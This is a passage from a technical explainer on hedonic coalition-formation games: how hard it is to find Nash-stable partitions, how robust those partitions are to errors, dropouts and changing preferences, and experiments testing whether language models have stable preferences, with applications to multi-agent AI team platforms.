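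They prove this by comparing what the other agents gain and lose when one agent moves. Everyone in the new coalition must like the newcomer, so they gain 1 each, while the agents left behind lose at most 1 each. The change in the other agents' total utility is therefore at least the number of new teammates minus the number of old ones. This difference is also the change in the number of pairs of agents sharing a coalition. That number can fall by at most $n(n-1)/2$ over the whole process, so the other agents' net loss over all moves is at most $n(n-1)/2$ too. Each mover gains at least 1, and total utility can't rise forever, so the moves must stop.

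Gairing and Savani proved that in symmetric games with large values, finding an individually stable partition, where members can veto anyone joining their coalition, is also PLS-complete. The problem becomes easy if members can instead veto anyone leaving. An agent that moves to a coalition where it gets a positive payoff must like at least one member, and by symmetry that member likes it back. Each can then stop the other from leaving, so neither moves again. If agents with a negative payoff go off alone first whenever their teammates allow it, no agent moves more than twice. The resulting partition is contractually Nash-stable, but some agents may be stuck in coalitions they want to leave.

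Small groups of agents don't need any of these conditions, because a computer can check every partition.

| Agents | Possible partitions |
|---|---|
| 6 | 203 |
| 9 | 21,147 |
| 10 | 115,975 |
| 15 | about 1.4 billion |
| 20 | about 52 trillion |

An exhaustive search works for any preferences and determines whether a Nash-stable partition exists. If there are several, the designer can choose the one with the largest stability margin or the highest total payoff. For larger groups, the designer can try a general-purpose solver for NP-complete problems. These solvers are fast on many practical inputs, but they aren't guaranteed to be fast on any given one.

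### Whether the agents' own moves end

Improving moves can fail to reach a Nash-stable partition even when one exists. This can happen in the earlier three-agent game, where agent 1 likes only agent 2, agent 2 likes only agent 3, and agent 3 likes only agent 1. Without the limit of two agents per team, the grand coalition is Nash-stable and gives each agent a payoff of 1.

If agents 1 and 2 are together, agents 2 and 3 each have an improving move. Agent 3 can join the pair, which forms the grand coalition and ends the process. Or agent 2 can leave agent 1 to join agent 3, which produces the same situation with the roles rotated. The process never ends if the agent who would leave the pair always moves first, but it ends after two moves on average if a coin toss decides who moves.

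Zech and Bullinger (2025) proved in *Deviation Dynamics in Cardinal Hedonic Games* that, given a game and a starting partition, it is NP-hard to decide whether some sequence of improving moves reaches a stable partition, and coNP-hard to decide whether every sequence does. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP, where a "yes" answer has evidence that is easy to check. A coNP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in coNP, where a "no" answer has such evidence. Both results hold for additively separable and fractional games, under Nash stability and under every voting rule they considered except unanimous consent from both coalitions.

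Their proof can use any unstable game as a building block. They connect it to a version of the exact-cover puzzle so that one agent can leave its coalition only if the puzzle has a solution. For the first question, they choose an unstable game that settles once agents like this one join its coalitions. For the second, they choose a game that is stable without this agent but can cycle once the agent is free to move. Predicting what the agents will do therefore requires solving the puzzle.

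When every member of both the coalition an agent leaves and the one it joins must consent, a sequence of improving moves always ends, because each move raises total utility. But Zech and Bullinger showed that the sequence may be exponentially long, even in an additively separable game where everyone starts alone. There is always a shorter route to the same partition in which each agent moves at most once. For example, nine agents that end up in three teams could get there in six moves. But the proof constructs the short route from the long one, so it doesn't help agents that don't yet know where they will end up.

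The long sequences depend on one-sided liking, where one agent values another positively and the other is indifferent to it. If $s$ of the $n$ agents have such a liking, Zech and Bullinger can quickly compute each step of a sequence with at most $s^s + n$ moves. With three such agents among twenty, that is at most 47 moves. When there are many such agents, nobody knows whether a fast method exists for finding a contractually individually stable partition in which no agent would rather be alone.

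A fast method exists if some agents are allowed to end up worse off than they would be alone. Bullinger and colleagues found that an earlier algorithm for this task could return an unstable partition, and they corrected the algorithm.

### Limits on team size and on who can interact

Limiting team size doesn't generally make the problem easier. Bullinger and colleagues proved that deciding whether a Nash-stable partition exists is NP-complete for every fixed upper limit of two or more, so it is hard even when agents can only work alone or in pairs. They proved the same when teams also have a minimum size, provided the maximum is at least four and larger than the minimum. The case where every team must have two or three members remains open.

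The proof for minimum sizes again uses run-and-chase, called a "cat-and-mouse" dynamic in the paper. One agent wants to join the others, who want to avoid it. It can enter any team with a free place, so the others can avoid it only in full teams. This forces them into the exact groupings that correspond to a solution of the puzzle.

Finding a stable partition into teams of at most two becomes easy if an agent needs its partner's consent to leave. The agents take turns, and each one that is still free picks its favourite among the other free agents, if it likes any of them. The picked agent may be unhappy, but it can't leave without the consent of the agent that picked it. When the maximum team size is three or more, deciding whether a partition that is stable under this consent rule (called contractually Nash-stable) exists is NP-complete.

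A designer can also restrict which agents interact. Igarashi and Elkind (2016), in *Hedonic Games with Graph-Restricted Communication*, studied games where a group can form a coalition only if links within the group connect all its members, directly or through other members. In a chain, each agent is linked only to its neighbours. In a star, one central agent is linked to all the others, which are not linked to each other. This resembles an AI system in which a coordinator directs separate workers.

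| Links between agents | Groups that 20 agents can form | Nash stability | Individual stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 210 | Fast to decide and find | Always exists, fast to find |
| Star | 524,307 | NP-complete to decide; PLS-complete to find if symmetric | Always exists, fast to find |
| All linked | 1,048,575 | NP-complete to decide; PLS-complete to find if symmetric | NP-complete to decide; PLS-complete to find if symmetric |

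The hardness results in the table are for additively separable games. Chains are easy because they allow so few groups. It is more surprising that Nash stability is hard for stars, since only the central agent's coalition can have more than one member and the only choice is who joins it.

Even in a chain, a Nash-stable partition may not exist. In Igarashi and Elkind's example, a centrist party can work with the left or the right, but those two can't form a coalition without it. When the left and the centre are together, the right wants to join them. If it does, the left leaves, and the centre then leaves the right and rejoins the left.

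These restrictions help much more with individual stability. If the links contain no loops, an individually stable partition exists whatever the agents' preferences, and Igarashi and Elkind give a fast algorithm for finding one. A designer who lets teams refuse newcomers therefore has a good reason to keep the network free of loops.

### Platforms that assign teams and agents that choose them

The hardness results imply that a platform can't count on a method that is fast for every game, unless widely held beliefs about computation are wrong. A typical game may still be easy, because the proofs use games with carefully chosen likes and dislikes, and nobody would expect that exact pattern among a platform's agents.

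For large groups with unstructured preferences, the more likely problem is that no Nash-stable partition exists, as in Bullinger and Kraiczy's random games with values centred on zero. If a platform's search fails, the platform usually can't tell whether no stable partition exists or the search missed one. It can still measure how far its best partition is from stability by calculating the most any agent could gain by moving.

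A platform can also put the agents directly into a partition instead of following their moves. It can simulate thousands of moves from many starting points, check the results and choose the best partition it finds. To do this, it needs to know the agents' preferences, which are 380 values in an additively separable game with 20 agents.

The hardness results also apply when agents sort themselves into groups without a central planner. If agents following simple rules always reached a Nash-stable partition quickly, a computer could solve the same problem quickly by simulating them. Each move also takes time and computation. In AutoScientists, regrouping means reopening a discussion among nine language-model agents, so even a few dozen moves could be too many.

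Agents can at least recognize a Nash-stable partition when they reach one. If each agent in turn compares all its options and none chooses to move, the partition is Nash-stable.

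## Theory for preferences that are misestimated or change

The proofs so far assume that the agents' values are known and fixed. But a platform that has to estimate 380 values for 20 agents will get some of them wrong, and the values may also change after the teams have formed. The two problems are mathematically the same, because in both cases the partition is Nash-stable for one set of values but the agents act on another.

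### How large an error a partition can absorb

Suppose that in an additively separable game, each value $v_i(j)$ is off by at most η in either direction. When agent $i$ compares its own coalition $S$ with another coalition $T$ that it could join, the difference is

$$u_i(S) - u_i(T \cup \{i\}) = \sum_{j \in S,\ j \neq i} v_i(j) - \sum_{j \in T} v_i(j)$$

$S$ and $T$ have no members in common, so each of the other $n-1$ agents appears at most once on the right-hand side and adds at most $\eta$ to the error. The total error is therefore at most $\eta(n-1)$. If the partition's stability margin $m$ is at least that large, the partition is also Nash-stable for the true values. If $m$ is smaller, no agent can gain more than $\eta(n-1) - m$ by moving.

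In the four-agent example, the two pairs have a margin of 1 and each agent values three others, so the safe shift is 1/3. Suppose agent 1's value for agent 2 falls by 0.4, from 3 to 2.6, and its values for agents 3 and 4 rise by 0.4, from 1 to 1.4. Joining the other pair is now worth 2.8 to agent 1, so it leaves and gains 0.2, which equals the limit of 3 × 0.4 − 1.

Agent 2 then follows, and all four agents end up together with at least 5 each, instead of at most 3. A designer therefore shouldn't always want a large margin.

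A sharper rule holds when teams are small, because only the members of $S$ and $T$ matter. If 20 agents form five teams of four, an agent considering a switch compares its three teammates with the four members of another team. The comparison uses 7 values instead of 19, so a margin of 1 allows for errors of about 0.14 in each value instead of 0.05.

The limit also assumes the worst case, in which an agent's values for its teammates fall and its values for the other team rise. If all of agent 1's values rise by the same amount, it stays in its pair until the rise exceeds 1. Independent errors partly cancel out. With 19 values and errors drawn uniformly between −η and η, the total error has a standard deviation of about 2.5η, far below the maximum of 19η. The rule is therefore very conservative for random estimation errors, but much less so for an instruction that turns an agent against its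 current teammates and towards another team.

*Flows and Decompositions of Games* (2010) gives a version for games in general. If no payoff differs by more than ε₀ between two games, an equilibrium of one is an approximate equilibrium of the other, in which no player can gain more than 2ε₀ by deviating. The factor of 2 appears because a platform may overestimate an agent's present payoff and underestimate the alternative, each by up to ε₀. This version also covers hedonic games that aren't additively separable, such as Guo and colleagues' game, which scores a team on its best member at each skill. If the platform knows every coalition's value to within 0.5, a margin of 1 is enough to guarantee Nash stability.

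### Preferences that are nearly symmetric

The same argument shows what remains of the existence guarantee when preferences are only roughly symmetric. Suppose there are symmetric numbers $w_{ij}$ such that every value $v_i(j)$ is within η of $w_{ij}$. The game with the values $w_{ij}$ has a Nash-stable partition, by Bogomolnaia and Jackson's theorem. Switching to the real values changes each comparison by at most $\eta(n-1)$, so no agent can gain more than that by moving. Values within η of symmetric therefore always allow a partition that is approximately Nash-stable with

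$$\varepsilon = \eta(n-1)$$

The best choice for $w_{ij}$ is the average of the two agents' values for each other, which makes η half of the largest disagreement between any two agents. In run-and-chase, Alice values Bob at −1 and Bob values Alice at 1, so the average is 0, η is 1 and ε is 1. Whether they are together or apart, one of them can gain exactly 1 by moving, so the limit can't be lowered for two agents.

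With 20 agents that never disagree by more than 0.2, ε is 1.9. That is a small gain if a typical team is worth 20 to its members, and a large one if the team is worth 2.

Agents can also reach such a partition on their own if they ignore small gains. *An α-potential game framework for N-player dynamic games* (2024) studies games in which a single function tracks every player's gain from a change of strategy up to an error α. For nearly symmetric hedonic games, the potential of the symmetric game is such a function, with α equal to $\eta(n-1)$. If agents move only when they gain more than $\eta(n-1)$, every move still raises the potential, so the moves must end. A designer could get agents to do this by charging a fixed fee for switching teams. In run-and-chase, a fee of 1 is enough to stop the chase.

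### Learning a stable partition from past records

These rules need a limit on the error in every value, but a platform may have no data about some pairs of agents. *Offline Learning of Nash Stable Coalition Structures with Possibly Overlapping Coalitions* (Cohen, 2026) studies a platform that has a fixed set of records of past teams and can't run new trials. Its example is a consulting firm that assigns staff to projects using old project results and peer reviews.

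In the model, there are $k$ possible teams, and an agent may join several of them at once. Any two agents value each other equally, at a number between −1 and 1, but this number can differ from one team to another. Cohen compares two kinds of record:

- **Semi-bandit feedback** shows how much each agent got from each of its teammates.
- **Bandit feedback** shows only each agent's total.

An agent's total value from its coalition may not be enough to predict whether it would switch to another. If agent A always works with both B and C and gets a total of 0, it may be indifferent to both, or it may value B at 1 and C at −1. In the second case, it would gain by joining B without C.

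To account for uncertainty, Cohen's algorithm compares a low estimate of what each agent gets now with a high estimate of what it could get elsewhere. It then looks for an assignment that minimizes the largest difference between the two. With high probability, no agent could actually gain more than this difference by changing its choice.

With semi-bandit feedback, Cohen's condition requires the records to include, for at least one Nash-stable outcome, every team size that could result when a single agent changes its choice. If any of these sizes is missing, there are games in which every algorithm leaves a gap of at least 1/2, however many records it has.

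The proof uses two games with six agents and two teams. In one game, the stable outcomes put two or all six agents in the first team, and in the other they put five there. In the records, the first team always has two, four or five members, and the records look the same in both games. An algorithm that puts five agents in the first team with probability $q$ leaves a gap of at least $q$ in one game and at least $1-q$ in the other, so the gap is at least 1/2 in one of them. The proof requires the value of a pair to depend on the size of its team. Otherwise the records would reveal the whole game, because they include every pair together in both teams.

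With bandit feedback, records that include all the right sizes still aren't enough. Cohen constructs two three-agent games that produce identical totals but have different stable outcomes, and proves that any algorithm leaves a gap of at least 1/20 in one of them, however large the dataset. A stricter condition is sufficient. For every change of choice an agent could make from some stable outcome, the records must be as informative as a large sample of the resulting teams. The algorithm can then use regression to estimate individual teammates' values from the totals.

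The size condition is also insufficient by itself. Suppose four agents must each join one of two teams, agents 1 and 4 value each other at either 1 or −1, and all other values are 0. The records contain three partitions: {1,2}, {3,4}; {1,2,3}, {4}; and {1}, {2,3,4}. Each team appears with one, two and three members, so the condition is met. But agents 1 and 4 never appear together, so the records can't show whether they like each other, and any definite assignment leaves a gap of 1 in one of the two cases. Cohen's guarantee for definite assignments therefore also requires the records to show the relevant pairs together.

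The guaranteed gap shrinks with the square root of the number of records, so halving it takes four times as many records. The constants are very large. For ten agents, five possible teams, 99% confidence and a favourable mix of team sizes, Cohen's formula for semi-bandit feedback requires about 14 trillion records to guarantee a gap of 1.

The experiments used far fewer, between 100 and 30,000 records of simulated teams, with 5 to 25 agents. Cohen reports that when all agents had chosen their teams at random, the estimated gap fell quickly at first, then more slowly, and became small. Larger groups needed more data. When only one agent had varied its choice, the estimated gap stayed high. The estimate is an upper limit, so a high figure may reflect the algorithm's uncertainty more than any agent's actual incentive to move. In either case, a platform can't certify the teams as stable.

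Many of these results let agents choose teams at random and measure stability by average payoffs before the draw. If values don't differ between teams, it is exactly stable by this measure for every agent to pick one team with equal probability, because all teams look the same in advance. After the draw, an agent may dislike its teammates and want to leave. Cohen recognizes that this solution ignores preferences and aims for outcomes that reflect them, but a small gap doesn't by itself rule out the random solution. A platform that needs lasting teams should check the gap for the actual assignment.

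### PAC stability

An older approach to incomplete data concerns core stability, where groups of agents leave together. Sliwinski and Zick (2017), in *Learning Hedonic Games*, adapted a standard idea from machine learning called "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning. The platform sees a random sample of coalitions, along with the value each member places on its coalition. It then proposes a partition π. If $D$ is the distribution that the sample came from, π is ε-PAC stable when

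$$\Pr_{S \sim D}[\text{all members of } S \text{ prefer } S \text{ to their coalitions in } \pi] < \varepsilon$$

An algorithm "PAC stabilizes" a class of games if, with probability at least $1-\delta$, it either finds a PAC-stable partition or correctly reports that no core-stable partition exists. The number of samples it needs must also grow reasonably slowly with the number of agents and the required accuracy.

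Here ε is a probability, whereas in approximate Nash stability it is the size of a gain. A group can therefore gain a lot by leaving a PAC-stable partition if that group rarely or never appears under $D$.

Sliwinski and Zick showed that, in additively separable games, a platform cannot rely on learning the agents' values and then computing a stable partition from them. Their example has five agents in a ring. Each agent values one neighbour at 2 and the other at 1, and the sample contains only the five neighbouring pairs. The platform quickly learns everything about these pairs, but nothing about how agents who aren't neighbours value each other.

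If those unseen values are all −4, every partition has at least one neighbouring pair that would rather leave together, so the probability of drawing such a pair is at least 1/5. If the unseen values are all zero or more, the grand coalition is core-stable. No partition works in the first case, but the platform can't report this, because the samples are the same in both cases and the report would be wrong in the second.

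Conversely, some games can be stabilized even though their preferences are too hard to learn. In top-responsive games, an agent judges a coalition by the best subgroup it contains and prefers smaller coalitions when that subgroup is the same. An agent that mainly wants to work with one particular specialist is an example. No algorithm can learn all such preferences from a reasonable number of samples, but Sliwinski and Zick give one that PAC stabilizes these games, provided it can tell from the values when two coalitions share the same best subgroup. For nine agents and ε and δ of 5%, it uses about 3 million samples. Nine agents can form only 511 coalitions, so a platform that can choose which coalitions to examine would do better to examine them all.

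Sliwinski and Zick also show that if the platform doesn't overestimate what any agent gets from its assigned coalition, a partition that is core-stable for the learned values is PAC-stable for the true ones. Cohen's algorithm also avoids overestimating agents' present payoffs.

Errors in the sampled values add another difficulty. *Noise Robust Core-stable Coalitions of Hedonic Games* (Trivedi and Hemachandra, 2021) describes a market analyst who predicts which of three manufacturers will work together. The analyst's noisy data indicate that manufacturers 1 and 2 will form a coalition, but under the manufacturers' true preferences, the only core-stable outcome is that all three stay alone.

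In Trivedi and Hemachandra's model, noise multiplies a coalition's value by the same random factor for all its members. For two agents and two possible factors, they found that a partition that looks stable is truly stable with a probability of at least 0.62, however likely each factor is. Even large errors can be harmless if they don't change the agents' rankings, as when noise always doubles every value. But a shared factor is a poor model of a prompt that affects only one member of a team.

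None of these core results carries over directly to Nash stability, since a core-stable partition need not be Nash-stable.

(Chowdhury, Nijasure and colleagues (2025), in *Hedonic Neurons*, applied PAC stability to language models, but the "agents" were neurons inside a model. Their results don't concern how models choose teammates.)

### Agents that drop out

An agent can also crash, run out of budget or leave to recharge. Its team then loses the agent's whole contribution at once, which is more than a small error in the values. Igarashi, Ota and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness against Agent Failure in Hedonic Games*, call a partition robust if it is stable and remains stable after the loss of any set of up to $k$ agents.

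In the four-agent example, the two pairs fail this test for $k = 1$. If agent 2 drops out, agent 1 is alone with a value of 0 and can get 2 by joining agents 3 and 4. The grand coalition survives any number of losses because all values are positive, so no remaining agent would rather be alone.

Igarashi and colleagues studied symmetric friend-oriented games, in which two agents are either friends, who value each other at $n$, or enemies, who value each other at −1. One friend outweighs any number of enemies. These games always have a Nash-stable partition, which is easy to find by putting each group of agents connected through friendships into its own coalition.

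A game with only three agents can have no robust partition. Suppose agent *b* is friends with *a* and *c*, who are enemies. If all three form one coalition, *a* and *c* each get 3 − 1 = 2 and *b* gets 6. This is the only Nash-stable partition, because *a* or *c* would want to join any coalition that contains *b*, and *b* would never stay alone. If *b* drops out, *a* and *c* separate because they are enemies. The game has no robust partition even under contractual individual stability, where members of both coalitions can veto a move.

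Igarashi and colleagues also showed that a partition that stays Nash stable after the loss of any $k$ agents exists if and only if, in every group of agents connected through friendships, either all members are friends with each other or each has at least $k+1$ friends. An agent with that many friends always has one left in its coalition. In a group where everyone is friends, the last remaining agent may be alone, but it has no friends elsewhere to join.

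Four agents in a ring, each friends with its two neighbours, can survive the loss of any one agent, but not always the loss of two. If a coordinator's workers are friends with it but not with each other, its loss can't be covered in this way, because each worker has no other friend.

A computer can check this condition quickly, but consent rules sometimes make the problem harder. It is NP-complete to decide whether a game has a partition that stays individually stable after the loss of any one agent. If both the coalition an agent leaves and the one it joins can veto the move, the problem is easy for one loss and NP-complete for two.

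A weaker guarantee holds for every additively separable game with symmetric preferences. Each such game has an individually stable partition in which no remaining agent would rather be alone after such losses, though some may want to switch teams.

### Preferences that respond to the agents' moves

Preferences can also change because of what the agents do to each other. *Causes of Stability in Dynamic Coalition Formation* (Boehmer, Bullinger and Kerkmann, 2022) studied two such effects. A resentful agent lowers its value for another agent by 1 each time that agent leaves it. An appreciative agent raises its value for another agent by 1 each time that agent joins it.

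Either resentment or appreciation ends run-and-chase. If Bob resents Alice for leaving, the value he places on her falls from 1 to 0, and he no longer gains by following her. If Alice appreciates Bob for joining her, the value she places on him rises from −1 to 0, and she no longer gains by leaving.

Boehmer and colleagues proved that in additively separable games, resentful agents always reach a Nash-stable partition if their moves are individually rational, meaning that an agent never moves to a coalition it likes less than being alone. The partition is stable for the agents' final values, not their initial ones.

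The proof assumes that the moves go on forever and derives a contradiction:

1. There are only finitely many possible moves, so after some point every move that still happens must happen infinitely often.
2. Suppose agent *i* keeps joining a coalition that contains agent *j*, and *j* keeps leaving *i*. Each time, *i*'s value for *j* drops by 1. Eventually any coalition with *j* is worse for *i* than being alone, and *i* can't join it again. So agents that *i* joins never leave *i* after this point.
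3. For the same reason, *i* never leaves an agent that has joined it. When *i* next moves, its coalition must therefore have exactly the same members as when *i* joined it, and *i* values them as it did then.
4. Each move thus takes *i* to a coalition it likes better than all the ones it joined before. There are finitely many coalitions, so *i* must eventually stop.

The second step depends on resentment adding up without limit. Boehmer and colleagues note that the guarantee holds for any fixed change but can fail if its size varies. For example, if Bob's value for Alice falls by 1/4, then 1/8, then 1/16 and so on, it never drops below 1/2, and he follows her forever.

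The outcome also depends on whose values change. If agents instead lower their values for those they leave, Alice only dislikes Bob more, and the run-and-chase continues.

Resentful agents may never reach a stable partition in a modified fractional game, where an agent's value for a coalition is its average value for the other members. A resentful agent lowers its value for another agent by 1 each time that agent leaves it. Boehmer and colleagues found a game in which six such agents can repeat a cycle of 18 moves forever. In each cycle, every agent leaves every other agent exactly once, so all the values and averages fall by 1 and the comparisons between coalitions stay the same.

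At the start of the first cycle, for example, one agent moves from a coalition where it averages 120 to one where it averages 125. After 200 cycles, the same move takes it from −80 to −75. The agent would do better alone, where it gets 0, but in the cycle it makes the smaller improvement. Requiring moves to be individually rational rules out this move. If agents used sums instead of averages, lowering every value by 1 would reduce an agent's total more in a large coalition than in a small one, so this construction wouldn't work.

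| Agents | Additively separable games | Modified fractional games |
|---|---|---|
| Resentful, individually rational moves | Moves always end | Moves always end |
| Resentful, any improving move | Open | Moves can cycle |
| Appreciative, any improving move | Open | Moves can cycle |

Boehmer and colleagues proved that the two open cases in the table are closely linked: a repeating cycle exists for resentful agents in some additively separable game if and only if one exists for appreciative agents in some such game. Running a cycle backwards turns the agents that someone leaves into agents that someone joins, which turns resentment into appreciation and vice versa.

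Boehmer and colleagues also simulated 100 additively separable games, each with 50 agents whose values for one another were random whole numbers between −100 and 100. All agents started alone, and the program picked up to 100,000 improving moves at random.

| Agents | Average number of moves | Typical result | Agents that would move under their original values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed values | No game ended | None | Not applicable |
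| Resentful | About 60,000 | Every agent alone | 50 |
| Appreciative | About 4,300 | One group of about 43 and one or two small ones | 22 |
| Both | About 15,000 | About five groups, the largest with 18 | 10 |

The failure with fixed values is unsurprising, since Bullinger and Kraiczy proved that games like these almost never have a Nash-stable partition when there are many agents. Resentful agents reached stability in every game, but only by leaving each other until nobody valued anyone positively and no teams were left. A platform that checked only for Nash stability would count this as a success.

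The results were more useful when agents largely agreed on who was capable. In another set of simulations, each agent had a base level of ability, and the values other agents gave that agent varied around this level with a standard deviation of 10. With fixed values, agents stopped moving in only 3 of 100 games. With resentment, appreciation or both, they stopped in all 100, after about 700 to 1,200 moves on average. About half the agents formed one large group, and the rest were alone or in pairs. Only about 5 of the 50 agents would have moved under their original values.

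This depended on agreement between the agents. When Boehmer and colleagues raised the standard deviation to 100, 75 of 100 games with resentful agents hadn't ended after 100,000 moves. The simulations allowed any improving move, so the proof for individually rational moves doesn't cover them. Even a proof that the moves end wouldn't guarantee that they end soon enough to be useful.

AI agents could respond to each other in this way if they keep a record of who left or joined them. A language-model agent that loses this record between rounds returns to its original values, so its past resentment can no longer stop a chase.

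### Changes that come from outside

The proof for resentment fails for new prompts because a prompt's effect has no fixed size and can go in either direction. A new prompt can also arrive when no agent has moved, so a settled partition may become unstable.

Suppose an operator alternates between telling two agents to collaborate and to work independently. The agents value each other at 1 under the first prompt and −1 under the second. Their preferences are always symmetric, and they reach a Nash-stable partition in one move after each change of prompt, but they keep joining and separating for as long as the prompts keep changing. A bound on the number of moves under fixed values therefore doesn't limit the total number of moves when the values change.

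The margin rule still applies, because it depends only on how far the values have shifted and not on why. To use it, a platform needs a limit on how much a prompt can change an agent's values, which is a question for experiments. (Some work on language-model agents starts instead from how often an agent repeats its answer to the same comparison.)

If preferences start out symmetric and a prompt shifts only one agent's values, each by at most $\eta$, the result for nearly symmetric games also applies. Averaging the two values in each pair gives a symmetric game whose values differ from the actual ones by at most $\eta/2$, so there is always a partition in which no agent can gain more than $\eta(n-1)/2$ by moving. The agents may have to regroup to reach it. If they instead stay in a partition whose margin was zero, the agent with the new prompt may gain up to $\eta(n-1)$ by leaving.

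Small shifts can also add up. In the four-agent example, a single change of 0.1 in each of agent 1's values is well within the safe limit of 1/3. Four such changes in the same direction total 0.4, which is enough to make agent 1 leave. A platform that edits its agents' prompts repeatedly therefore has to compare their current values with the ones it used to form the teams, not just with those before the latest edit.

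## Experiments on whether language models have stable preferences

A platform can use the margin rule only if it knows how far its agents' values can shift. If the agents are language models, it also has to know whether they have the kind of values that hedonic games require. Researchers have studied this mainly by having models make thousands of choices between pairs of options. The options are usually outcomes, tasks or texts, so the results are only indirect evidence about how models choose teammates.

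### What a hedonic game requires of a player

Testing a partition for Nash stability requires each player to have a ranking of the coalitions it could belong to, and that ranking must not change during the test. This depends on four properties, and a model can have some without the others.

- **Completeness.** For any two coalitions, the agent prefers one or is indifferent. An answer of "it depends" is neither. If an agent is indifferent between all coalitions, it never has a Nash deviation, but its margin is zero.
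- **Transitivity.** An agent that prefers team X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z. One agent that violates this can make a game unstable by itself. If it prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, it always wants to switch, even if nobody else ever moves.
- **Repeatability.** The agent gives the same answer when it faces the same comparison again. The probability of this is its preference consistency.
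- **Invariance to wording.** The answer doesn't depend on details such as which team the prompt lists first.

Small inconsistencies in agents' answers add up. If nine agents in three teams all prefer to stay but give the wrong answer 5% of the time, all 27 comparisons will favour staying only 25% of the time.

*Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) combines transitivity and repeatability in one condition. A ranking fits a model if, for every pair of options, the model chooses the higher-ranked one with probability at least λ. At λ = 0.5, the ranking only has to match the model's more frequent choice. A platform that asks each question once needs a ranking that fits at a λ close to 1.

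*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) also tests whether a model's choice between two options depends on what else is offered. Adding a third option that is clearly worse than both shouldn't change the odds of choosing one over the other. Similarly, adding an unattractive team shouldn't affect how an agent compares the existing ones.

### Evidence for a single ranking

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested 23 models on 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or global poverty falling by 10%. Each prompt showed two outcomes, labelled A and B, and told the model to reply with only the letter of the one it preferred. The researchers showed each pair in both orders, usually ten times, and recorded how often the model chose each outcome.

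They then fitted a utility function to these choices. In their model, the value of an outcome $x$ varies from one answer to the next around a mean $\mu(x)$, with variance $\sigma^2(x)$. Let $d$ be the mean of $x$ minus the mean of $y$, and let $s^2$ be the sum of their variances. The model then chooses $x$ over $y$ with probability

$$\Phi(d/s)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. If both variances are 1, the model chooses the better outcome 76% of the time when the means differ by 1 and 98% of the time when they differ by 3. Inconsistent answers are therefore compatible with a single ranking, as long as they occur mostly between outcomes of similar value.

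In larger models, the fitted utilities predicted new choices more accurately and preference cycles were rarer. In the largest ones, fewer than 1% of random triples formed a cycle, compared with 25% for a model choosing at random. Mazeika and colleagues also found that larger models answered more decisively, which they interpret as their preferences becoming more complete. This is weak evidence of completeness, because the prompt didn't let models decline to choose.

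The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini changed little when the researchers translated the questions into six other languages, rephrased them, added typing errors or relabelled the options. Long software-engineering logs placed before the questions also had little effect.

### Evidence that the format shapes the answer

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and came to a very different conclusion. They first gave the models 180 questions from international opinion surveys. They reversed the order of the possible answers, or asked for the number of an answer instead of its text. These changes often shifted the answers by more than the standard deviation between the answers of people in different countries, which is 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

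In a second experiment, the models compared 600 pairs of cover letters that had the same content but different cultural tones, such as individualist or collectivist. Khan and colleagues varied the task in four ways and measured the effect on six cultural dimensions.

| Change to the task | Dimensions with a significant effect | Largest significant effect |
|---|---|---|
| Rating the letters together or separately | 3 of 6 | 0.17 |
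| Using a scale of 4, 5 or 6 points | 5 of 6 | 0.09 |
| Acting as hiring manager, applicant or career coach | 3 of 6 | 0.37 |
| Giving reasons before the rating | 3 of 6 | 0.77 |

The effect sizes in the middle two rows measure the spread among three averages, while the others compare two averages, so the two kinds aren't exactly comparable. But the effect of giving reasons is clearly large. In a system such as AutoScientists, an agent's one-letter answers to a questionnaire may therefore not predict which team it chooses after a discussion.

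Khan and colleagues also re-examined a finding by Mazeika and colleagues that GPT-4o values lives in some countries more than in others. On a four-point scale with no neutral answer, GPT-4o again favoured some of the 11 countries. When they added "No preference" as a fifth point, the model chose that answer for every pair.

### How each side answers the other

*Utility Engineering* came out first but already contains a partial answer. Mazeika and colleagues found that when a model has no strong preference, it often picks the same letter whichever outcome the letter stands for. GPT-4o tended to pick A, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to pick B. They argue that this is how a model expresses indifference when it has to choose. Averaging over both orders of the options turns such answers into a 50–50 split, and the fitted utilities then predict other choices better. But averaging would also improve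 predictions if the models had a habit of picking one letter and that habit outweighed their weaker preferences.

Mazeika and colleagues also note that a model may deny valuing some lives more than others when asked directly, even though its choices follow a pattern. On this view, "No preference" could be an answer the model learned to give on sensitive subjects. Khan and colleagues reply that forcing the model to choose produces the pattern, though they accept that models may have stable preferences in narrow cases.

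The size of the differences between options helps reconcile the two sets of results. Many of Mazeika's outcomes are far apart in value, so a small change in wording rarely reverses the choice, whereas Khan's cover letters were deliberately similar. Choosing between two teams of agents that all run on the same model is probably more like choosing between the cover letters.

In a hedonic game, whether agents can answer "No preference" may affect whether a partition counts as Nash-stable. An agent that gives this answer when comparing its own team with another has no Nash deviation to that team. If the platform forces the same agent to choose, it may pick the other team and move.

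In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) found this kind of neutrality in many models. They let 24 models answer "equal preference" or "depends" when comparing abstract values such as truthfulness and privacy. Depending on the model, 48% to 100% of the answers were neutral.

They also compared these stated preferences with the values the models favoured in 3,000 concrete dilemmas. When Llama-3.1-405B had to choose in both settings, the rank correlation between the two was about 0.2. Allowing neutral answers only to the abstract questions filtered out weak preferences and raised the correlation to about 0.7. When neutral answers were allowed in both settings, the correlation fell to about zero or below for many models. A model may therefore have a few firm preferences that carry over to its behaviour without having a complete ranking.

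### Tests on newer models

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 models start on whichever task they chose, because a model can state a preference without having to act on it. The models ranged from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT 5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Each made 900 choices between questions to answer and 720 choices between occupational tasks.

More capable models had fewer preference cycles on the questions (a correlation of −0.67), partly because some weaker models tended to choose whichever option was in a certain position. Without the six models most biased by position, the correlation was −0.60, and the rank correlation was no longer statistically significant. For the occupational tasks, the correlation without the biased models was only −0.25, which could easily be due to chance. Wang and colleagues prefer the results for all models because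 they regard a choice that depends on position as incoherent too.

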